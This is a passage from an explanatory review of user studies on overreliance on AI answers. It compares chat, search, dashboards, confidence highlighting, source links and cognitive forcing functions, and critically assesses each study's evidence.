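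| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format made no significant difference to the credibility ratings of the true texts, but the chat and forum formats raised the ratings of the false ones. This means that readers of those formats were worse at telling true texts from false ones, since a general tendency to believe would have raised both ratings. The average rating for false texts still stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every format. On the whole, people who read the chat version did not believe in urine therapy, but they were less sure that it was wrong.

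The forum had the smallest gap, so the effect does not depend on people thinking that a machine wrote the text. People who often used language models rated the chat texts no differently from those who rarely did, so the effect did not depend on inexperience either. But the formats differed in other ways. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post came from a username that suggested medical expertise, which alone could explain why people believed it.

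Two false texts are also too few to represent health misinformation, and one of the "true" texts, on soaking the feet in warm water to bring down a fever, rests on limited evidence. Most participants came from a university pool, 80% were women, and all saw static images, so they could not ask questions or check the claims. Together, this study and the experiments by Anderl and colleagues are still reasonable evidence that presenting information as a conversation makes errors somewhat harder to notice. The size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

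### One answer in place of several sources

A chatbot also replaces a page of sources with one answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, studied this change with 90 people who played the owner of a delivery business. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, that returned a written answer. The tool could not refer back to earlier questions because the researchers wanted the two groups to differ mainly in the kind of response they received.

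On the four routine tasks, accuracy was about 92% with web search and 95% with the language model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People using the language model took 1.6 minutes per task, and those using web search took 3.4. The fifth task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that task, accuracy was 93% with web search and 47% with the language model. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, but the language model group enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

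The 47% figure overstates how well these users caught errors. Of the 51 people with the language model, 24 chose the correct car because the tool had given them correct information. The other 27 received a wrong answer and all chose the wrong car. None of them caught the error, although it gave a large SUV an oddly small cargo space. Whether people received the error depended partly on how they asked. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the whole question, while the 11 people who used four or more queries all got correct answers.

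The web searchers may never have seen the wrong figure, so their 93% does not show that they would have noticed it. Li and Aral object to several earlier comparisons, including this one, because groups using different systems may see different information as well as different interfaces. A stricter test would put the same wrong figure at the top of a search page, with the right one further down. Still, the experiment shows that people can readily accept wrong answers without any conversation. A search page, like a dashboard, can show several figures together, and a wrong one may stand out because it disagrees with the rest, while a user given a single answer sees no disagreement unless she asks again.

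The peer-reviewed version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), reports the same figures. It adds that participants who thought the tool less reliable complained about the lack of sources. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so its error rate can't be applied to current products, but research on other tasks has found a similar pattern. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, describe a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims either with ChatGPT or by reading Wikipedia passages. Those with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but did worse when its explanation was wrong.

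Finding more sources does not always help people judge whether a story is true. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching online for a false or misleading news story made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. But people may learn less deeply from a language model's summary than from web links, even when the core facts are the same, according to *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

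### Colouring the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to restore some of the missing warning signs. Each of the 120 participants used a language model to make three choices between SUVs. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements coloured red where the model's confidence was low and green where it was high. A third group saw only the red highlighting.

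The colours came from token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word or number. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Suppose it is about to state a cargo space and gives a probability of 40% to "47", 35% to "89" and the rest to other tokens. If it then writes 47.2, the tool colours the figure red. The figure would be green if "47" had a probability above 50%. For measurements above 1, the tool ignored the digits after the decimal point. The team used GPT-3, an even older model, because GPT-3.5 did not make these probabilities available.

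On the third task, in which the model's first answer often contained an error, accuracy was 26% without colours, 58% with red and green, and 53% with red alone. The colours led users to do extra checking mostly when the answer was wrong. Among participants with colours who opened with a complete question, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up in the second task, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third, where it was wrong. Without colours, only 2 of 19 asked one in either task. Users' ratings of the tool's reliability did not change significantly.

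The experiment's design favoured the colours. The researchers chose a car for which the model was likely to give a wrong answer with low confidence. They also supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so a user who asked again got correct information, whereas in practice a second query may repeat the error.

A token probability measures how strongly the model favours a continuation, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model that has learned a false figure from many web pages may give it a high probability, and the tool would colour it green. Newer methods have a similar weakness. The detector in *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) looks for the group of adjacent words in which the model was least confident. It works best when an error causes a local drop in confidence, and errors stated with uniformly high confidence may need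 an outside check. *SpanUQ* (2026), which also marks doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. Highlighting could therefore increase overreliance on confident errors. It may work better when based on something other than the model's confidence. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research on AI-written code in which highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to edit helped more than highlighting by token probability.

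Li and Aral also tested highlighting, with less encouraging results. It made people less trusting of AI answers and less willing to share them, both when it marked only low confidence and when it marked high and low confidence in green and red. No group saw high-confidence marks alone. People with highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results, whereas the car buyers asked more questions. This may be because the car buyers had to find the right answer and could easily ask again, while Li and Aral's participants were rating answers on subjects such as gun control and inflation. Li and Aral measured only trust, so we cannot tell whether highlighting improved discernment.

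A chatbot can also express uncertainty in words. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues on medical questions, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, though how much depended on the wording. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and those who did agreed with the chatbot less blindly. Yazan and colleagues report that overall accuracy was still below that of people who had no AI.

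### Explanations and source links

Links to sources could bring back some of what a search page offers. They are now common in commercial chatbots, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), although a chatbot may misrepresent the page it links to or invent a source.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links and explanations separately. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three working links, both or neither. The d′ and c in this table are calculated from the pooled acceptance rates with the formulas used earlier for the invented trip planner.

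| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept whatever Theta told them, which lowered c. Links mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which raised d′ and left c almost unchanged.

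ChatGPT added explanations by default when the researchers collected its answers, so some of the credibility of a chat answer may come from its explanation, which would have the same effect in an article. Many people also failed to use the evidence in the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

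Links alone gave the lowest overreliance, but they are not necessarily the best design for every system. Adding an explanation to the links raised correct decisions by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered them by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at these same rates regardless of the system's overall accuracy, links alone would lead to more correct decisions only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, adding the explanation would raise correct decisions from about 69% to 74%.

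In the Theta experiment, most participants (189 of 308) did not open a link in any of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who clicked ended up correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of people who click. Even after opening a source, people mostly stayed with the wrong answer. Links also made participants more confident in their decisions when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7 with links alone, compared with 4.92 with nothing added).

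The links in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Li and Aral also tested broken and invented links, and found that both valid and invalid links made people trust an AI answer more. A link may help someone discover an error if she opens it, but otherwise it may just make the answer look better supported. Which effect is more common depends on how often people click. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) studied several current chat systems and found that hover and click rates for references were below 25% in every one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

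### Who checks an answer

Yazan and colleagues put a chatbot and a web search button on the same page, which is closer to how people now look things up. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each participant three right and three wrong answers, all with working links. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

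Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was mostly a matter of habit. Across the six questions, 82 participants consulted a non-AI website every time, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. Only about 1% of the non-AI pages people opened came from links in the chatbot's answers, so those who checked generally looked elsewhere.

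Opening more ordinary websites did not predict better answers, but the study was a hard test of web search. The researchers had used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. Consulting another AI source did predict higher accuracy overall, but a separate analysis of the chatbot's right and wrong answers showed a clear benefit only for the right ones. In those cases, the second source seems to have reassured people who might otherwise have rejected the answer. Participants chose where to look, so neither result comes from random assignment.

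The researchers did assign the chatbot's tone at random. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When its answer was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed were about twice as high as with the neutral version. The paper presents this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree in general without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7, so the experiment compared two degrees of warmth.

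The chatbot was also wrong half the time, far more often than in normal use. Yazan and colleagues had hoped to use a public collection of questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models could answer most of them, so the team had to write five of the six questions itself. If errors were rarer, people would probably check even less.

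## Data analysis by chat, by dashboard and by editable steps

In controlled comparisons with language models, the advantage of dashboards over chatbots for checking has been harder to find than expected. A dashboard is a screen of charts, tables and filters that keeps the data in view while the user thinks, which should make checking easier than a chatbot's single answer does. Shneiderman made much the same argument for direct manipulation in 1997.

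### Factory managers with a chatbot or a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries made decisions about a simulated factory. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o was used by 64 of them, and a dashboard by the other 70. Both tools gave access to the same year of machine signals, alarms and maintenance records.

All participants did three tasks in the same order. In the easiest, they found the day in May when the factory used the most energy. They then chose the two cutting machines that wasted the most energy while idle. In the hardest, they assigned a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines from different families, weighing downtime, scrap, costs and other factors. The researchers scored each task's complexity by counting the pieces of information needed at each step and adding two points for every link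 between steps. The tasks scored 3, 9 and 31.

| Task | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak day in May | 0.93 | 0.86 | 81 s | 118 s |
| Idle cutting machines | 0.87 | 0.83 | 209 s | 181 s |
| Three crews | 0.47 | 0.50 | 380 s | 339 s |

Accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.756 with chat and 0.730 with the dashboard across the tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). But chat led by 0.077 on the May question and trailed by 0.032 on the crew task. That shift of 0.109 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.028 to 0.188. The researchers write in their discussion that no single task showed a reliable difference, although their estimates put chat's lead on the May question between 0.02 and 0.13. The dashboard's small lead on the crew task could be due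 to chance.

Relative speed changed more sharply. Chat users needed 31% less time than dashboard users on the May question and 12% more on the crew task, so the ratio of chat time to dashboard time rose by a factor of 1.63 (interval 1.35 to 1.98). Nearly all of that rise came between the May question and the idle machines task, and the dashboard was not reliably faster on either of the harder tasks.

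Participants also rated how demanding each task felt on a standard workload questionnaire. Chat felt easier throughout, but its advantage fell from about 20 points out of 100 on the May question to about 11 on the crew task. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the advantage fell from 1.74 to 0.91 and then to 0.78, an overall drop of 0.96 (interval 0.46 to 1.46).

Complexity may not be the only reason for these changes. The task order was fixed, so people had more practice by the time they reached the crew task, and a dashboard probably takes longer to learn than a chat window. Chat users could also paste in the task wording. The 29 of 64 who pasted some or all of it at least once were about 59 seconds faster per task than the others, but no more accurate. The low scores on the crew task also need careful interpretation, because several answers were defensible and the researchers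 ranked them with a formula whose weights they had chosen themselves.

For oversight, the main limitation is that the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, so the experiment doesn't show which group would have noticed one. They measured reliance only by what participants said they intended to do. Chat users were no more willing than dashboard users to act solely on information from their interface (p = 0.44), or after a colleague's second opinion. They were more willing to act once they had verified the information with another analytical tool (p = 0.009). The researchers suggest that outside verification matters more for a conversation than for a dashboard. That is plausible, but they had not validated the questions, and people who say they would check often don't. In the experiment with the invented assistant Theta, most participants never opened a link.

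An earlier, smaller study by the same group more directly supports using the dashboard for checking. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used both interfaces on four simulated tasks, and the researchers then interviewed them. Chat made information easier to get, while the dashboard remained valuable for seeing the overall picture and verifying information. Eighteen of the 20 came from computer science, so they were probably more comfortable with dashboards than most people.

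### Explaining a model's advice in conversation

An interface can also help people check a prediction by explaining how the model reached it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explainable AI (XAI) does this better through a conversation than through a dashboard. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

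One group saw only the recommendation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which features of the application mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot with buttons and menus, and a fourth could type questions to a chatbot built on GPT-4. A fifth used a scripted chatbot that also compared the explanations with each participant's own reasons, and did about as well as the third group.

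| | No explanations | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chat on any measure of understanding or trust, and they described their hypothesis about understanding as unsupported. They nonetheless report in their abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

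The difference is much clearer in the bottom row of the table. People kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 57% of the time without explanations, but only 29% of the time with a dashboard. Explanations of either kind made people more willing to follow the AI, as in the Theta experiment. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation believe they understand more than they do. Following every recommendation would have scored 70%, more than any group scored.

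People using the GPT-4 chat were the least likely to keep their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and did significantly worse than those using the dashboard. They were also worse at naming the features that had driven the AI's predictions, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. The fluent conversation seems to have made the AI more persuasive without helping people understand it. However, the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten loans, so each person's rate of resisting wrong advice is based on three decisions at most. The dashboard also showed one explanation at a time behind tabs, so its users lost some of the overview that a dashboard is supposed to provide.

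Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, directly measured how well people detect a model's errors. They deliberately used little data to train a model to predict hourly bike rentals, so that it made odd mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants saw the same dashboard, which plotted how each feature affected the prediction. Half could also question a chatbot built on a language model, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals each time. The researchers then took the help away and asked them to identify the ranges of temperature, wind and other features where the model was most wrong.

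Even with plots, feedback and help, both groups missed about two thirds of the ranges where the model was weak. Chatbot users identified 34% and the others 31% (p = 0.55), while guessing would have given 17%. The two groups' own rental forecasts were about equally good, and both beat the model's. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Participants also made only modest use of the help. The experiment compared two additions to a dashboard, so we don't know how people would have done with a chatbot alone.

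### Hidden filters and the Keyhole Effect

These experiments involved separate, fairly short tasks. The usual argument for a persistent display is about longer analyses, where earlier choices affect later results. Suppose an analyst tells a chatbot to leave out one product category and, a few messages later, to look only at Europe. After several more messages, both filters are still active but neither is on the screen. If she has forgotten them, she may mistake a drop in European sales for a drop in total sales.

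Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, turns this problem into a formula. The name comes from work by Woods in 1984 on control displays that showed operators only a small part of a large system at a time. Let m be the number of things an analyst must keep track of to reason correctly, such as filters, charts and rival explanations. Let v be the number of these visible on the screen, and W the number she can hold in working memory, which Reddy takes to be about four. Her overload is then

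O = max(0, m − v − W)

With eight things to track and one visible in a chat, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If a side panel keeps the filters on screen, making four things visible, the overload is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. A dashboard that shows seven leaves spare capacity. Reddy argues that errors become more likely whenever the overload is above zero, and that people should therefore use chat mainly to state a goal and summarise the results, and use visible controls to filter and compare.

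Reddy's numbers are theoretical and were not measured in users, and the paper presents the overload figures as illustrative. Its estimate that 50 filtering and navigation steps would take about eight minutes by chat and one minute by mouse comes from models of typing and pointing speed. The overload figure for chat depends heavily on the assumption that a chat shows only one relevant thing. A chat window often has room for several results, and a chatbot could repeat the active filters with every answer. If four of the eight things were visible, the formula would give no overload for chat either.

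The factory experiment also fits the theory poorly, because the crew task drew on 16 pieces of information and still felt easier with chat. Perhaps the chatbot combined many of the figures, so its users had less to hold in mind. But a manager who never sees the separate figures can't easily tell whether the chatbot combined them properly. Low workload may therefore mean that the interface is well designed, or that the user has stopped doing the part of the work where she would notice an error.

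### Editing the assumptions behind an analysis

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people who regularly analysed data as they used ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. A typical AI message contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and a conversation had about 20 such messages. In these long conversations, participants often lost track of what the system had assumed. Of their 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption. Several people wanted an undo button, and one tried asking the AI to ignore all the previous data cleaning and start again.

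The team then built two interfaces that show the AI's assumptions and let users edit them. "Phasewise" covers the whole task at once, listing first the assumptions about each relevant column of the data and the desired output, then a plan in plain language, and finally the code. "Stepwise" works through one small goal at a time, each with its own assumptions and code. When a user changes an assumption in either interface, the system regenerates what depends on it and keeps the old version in a separate tab. Phasewise gives users more control over the plan from the start, but also more to read at once.

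Eighteen experienced Python users tried both interfaces and a plain chat, with two tasks on each. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI would fail without help. In one dataset, only the first tag in each list began with a capital letter, so a program that grouped the tags could count the same theme twice. The researchers ran every task ten times on every system, and the AI failed each time.

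Participants felt significantly more in control with the editable versions and found it easier to intervene, correct mistakes and verify results. But they were no more successful or faster than with plain chat. The procedure may have hidden a difference in success, because Kazemitabaar and colleagues told participants that finding the AI's mistakes was their responsibility. An experimenter also checked their solutions and gave up to two hints about the planted problems, help that analysts don't have in ordinary work.

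The editable versions had other features that the chat lacked, including a code editor and a side panel for questions about the data, so the steps may not explain all of the preference. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is obsolete, and current models would probably handle inconsistent capital letters without help. Still, the design makes a wrong assumption easier to find because it shows each assumption as a short sentence next to the column it concerns. In a chat, the analyst may have to work out the assumption from the code.

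### Showing what a chatbot has retrieved

An office assistant that answers from a company's files has a similar problem, because it may accurately summarise the wrong documents, and the summary alone gives the user little reason to suspect the mistake. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a map to a chatbot modelled on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The map divides the company's documents into rectangles by topic, with a dot for each email, file, meeting or message. When the user asks a question, the dots for the retrieved items light up. If she asks about marketing and no dots light up in the marketing rectangle, the retrieval has gone wrong. She can open individual files, or drag a group of documents into the chat so that the next answer draws on them.

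Fourteen people used the plain chatbot and then VizCopilot on invented data from a company with about 1,000 employees. With the plain chatbot, some tried to find out what an answer was based on by repeating or rewording the question, mostly without success. With VizCopilot's map, they could look at the files behind an answer. When asked "Who is Liam Johnson?", the system treated different employees with that name as one person. Ten of the 14 participants noticed this kind of mix-up when they looked at the files.

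That is a high rate for an error in a fluent summary, but we can't say how much the map contributed, because everyone used the plain chatbot first and Lee and colleagues do not report how many people noticed the mix-up there. Participants were less likely to check an answer when their question felt simple, and they often misjudged which questions were simple. The researchers kept the map always on screen partly because people often don't recognise when they need to check an answer, but several participants would have preferred to open the map on demand.

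### Which tasks suit which form

Psychologists explain these differences with cognitive fit theory, according to which people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the reasoning the task requires. Figliè and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris in which a text interface gave more accurate results on simple tasks and a visual one on complex tasks. Figliè and colleagues' own factory data suggest the same pattern, but the difference is statistically clear only for simple tasks.

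Chat suits a question with one definite answer in the data, such as the peak day in May. For these questions, it was faster, less tiring and slightly more accurate than a visual display. When a decision depends on comparing many figures, neither was clearly more accurate in the experiments. A visual display is still the safer choice if somebody has to justify the decision, because they can point to the figures behind it. Editable steps suit a long analysis with many unstated assumptions, and a map of the sources suits a summary of many documents, though the evidence for both is mostly what users reported.

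The user's experience also matters. In the factory experiment, managers who rated their own data skills as low scored 0.12 higher with chat than with the dashboard, while the others did about equally well with either. This is only suggestive, because the planned comparison between people with high and low ratings was not significant. Reddy acknowledges a similar result for StatZ, a conversational guide to statistics that was faster and more accurate than established statistical software, particularly for novices. StatZ suggests suitable methods and prevents common errors, so novices don't have to know which test to choose, but they would also find it hard to tell when it had suggested the wrong one.

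## Interfaces that make users think before they accept an answer

In both the Theta experiment and the loan experiment, explanations made people more willing to follow an AI's advice, even when the advice was wrong. Designers had hoped that seeing a model's reasoning would help users spot where it fails. One alternative is the cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes users think before they can see or accept an AI answer. Another is to keep explanations but choose ones that are very easy to check.

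### Pairs compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In the main analysis, human-AI pairs did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The pairs did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

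Whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison. Results varied widely between experiments, so explanations may still help in some settings. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, people working with it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

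One of the studies in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI when identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, making users think will mainly help those who know something about the question.

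### Deciding first, waiting or asking for the answer

In medicine, cognitive forcing functions include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice. They argued that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rarely weigh each recommendation, and that they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

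The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI named the ingredient to remove and suggested four substitutes, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it suggested removing an ingredient that contained few carbohydrates.

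Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. The three forcing versions gave the same explanation but delayed it:

- **Decide first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.
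- **Ask for the answer:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the table pools them.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
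| Best replacement overall, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Interfaces that made participants think before accepting an answer reduced how often they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, but did not improve overall accuracy. Since one suggestion in four was wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, participants removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time without these interfaces and 67% with them. In 100 decisions, the interfaces therefore led to about five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right.

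By the formulas used earlier, d′ rises from about 0.22 to 0.49, and c moves from −0.47 to −0.19. Forcing therefore seems to have made people somewhat more discerning and more cautious. The estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages and the participants had more than two options. Wrong advice still did harm, since people with forcing found the right ingredient in only 27% of these meals, while people without AI found it in 49%.

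According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. But in the direct comparison, participants found the forcing versions only slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), and the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off is mostly a correlation: when the AI was wrong, performance was worse where trust and liking were higher. This could reflect differences between people as much as between designs.

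Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thinking. In the half of the sample with higher scores, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy demanding thinking, and may widen the gap between the two groups.

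That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because they analysed the halves separately and did not report a test of the difference between them. When the AI was wrong, both halves removed the right ingredient much more often with forcing (29% compared with 8% in the higher half, and 26% compared with 9% in the lower). The lower half showed no clear benefit only on the stricter measure, which also required finding the best replacement. The higher half trusted and liked the forcing versions significantly less, although they gained at least as much from them.

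### When checking costs less than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. Many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, to verify an AI's calorie estimate for a photographed meal, a user may have to guess the calories in every ingredient.

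The paper makes this argument in words, but a simple inequality captures it. Let B be how much more a right answer is worth to the user than a wrong one, and q the probability, in her view, that the AI is wrong. If a check always reveals an error and leads to the right answer, its expected benefit is q × B. Let T be the cost of doing the task herself, which is her only way to check without an explanation, and E the verification cost when she has one. The explanation changes what she does only if

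E < q × B < T

She will check the answer with or without the explanation if q × B is above T, and will accept it unchecked either way if q × B is below E.

Suppose a user earns 50 cents for each maze she solves, values her time at 12 cents a minute, and thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking its answer is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents to her. Solving a large maze by hand takes two minutes, or 24 cents of her time, so without an explanation she accepts the AI's answer. If the AI highlights its path, she can follow it in 20 seconds, or 4 cents, so she checks. If the AI describes the path in words ("left, up, right..."), following it takes 90 seconds, or 18 cents, so she accepts the answer unchecked. A small maze takes only 15 seconds to solve, or 3 cents, so she solves it herself with or without the highlighting.

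The inequality also explains why users tend to check more reliable systems less. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth 1 cent, and the user will no longer follow even the highlighted path.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time in the main studies. Without explanations, people overrelied more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. Written directions were no better than no explanation. Overreliance fell when the researchers offered 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze.

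In one version, the highlighting turned blue wherever the AI's path went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see it is wrong. In the last study, participants gave up more pay to get explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read, as the account predicts.

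The highlighting probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more cautious. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes, where general suspicion of an AI that is right 80% of the time would be expected to do little good. But the mazes were an unusually favourable case. Every wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall, so anyone could check the explanation. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer often has no such visible flaw, and the Theta experiment showed that people can miss even a plain contradiction.

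On this account, forcing functions work by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking. That fits the design in which users decide before they see the AI's answer, because once they have done the work, comparing the two answers takes little effort. A compulsory wait is harder to explain, since it lasts 30 seconds whether or not users think. Perhaps they give up less by thinking when they have nothing else to do.

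### Questions about an AI's plan

The meal and maze tasks had short answers, but many current systems first produce a plan and then a long draft, so users have to judge a whole approach. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing 971 words of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which was repeated in the draft.

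Before giving a final verdict, one group had to pick a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers counted a case as overreliance if a participant's written feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft.

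Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question, and the difference between these two groups was significant. No forcing group differed significantly from the control group. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful.

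In the raw averages, the assumptions group also had the lowest underreliance, which suggests better discernment, but that difference was not significant. A further analysis that adjusts for the task and for differences between people seems to contradict these averages. The assumptions group judged the plans and drafts most accurately in the raw data but least accurately in the adjusted results, at 33% compared with 52% for the control group.

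The ranking of the tasks also reverses, with participants doing worse on the flawed plans in the raw data and better on them in the adjusted results. The adjusted analysis may have counted correct judgments as incorrect, which would reverse both patterns. The paper describes the two sets of results as consistent and does not discuss the reversal. Until someone resolves this, the experiment cannot show whether the question helped people judge the plans.

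In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions did change what participants looked at. Some who had gone straight to the draft now read the plan, and many returned to the source material. Six preferred the question about assumptions and four the what-if question. One participant, who wanted neither, said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

### Psychiatric risk, manipulative advice and reflective writing

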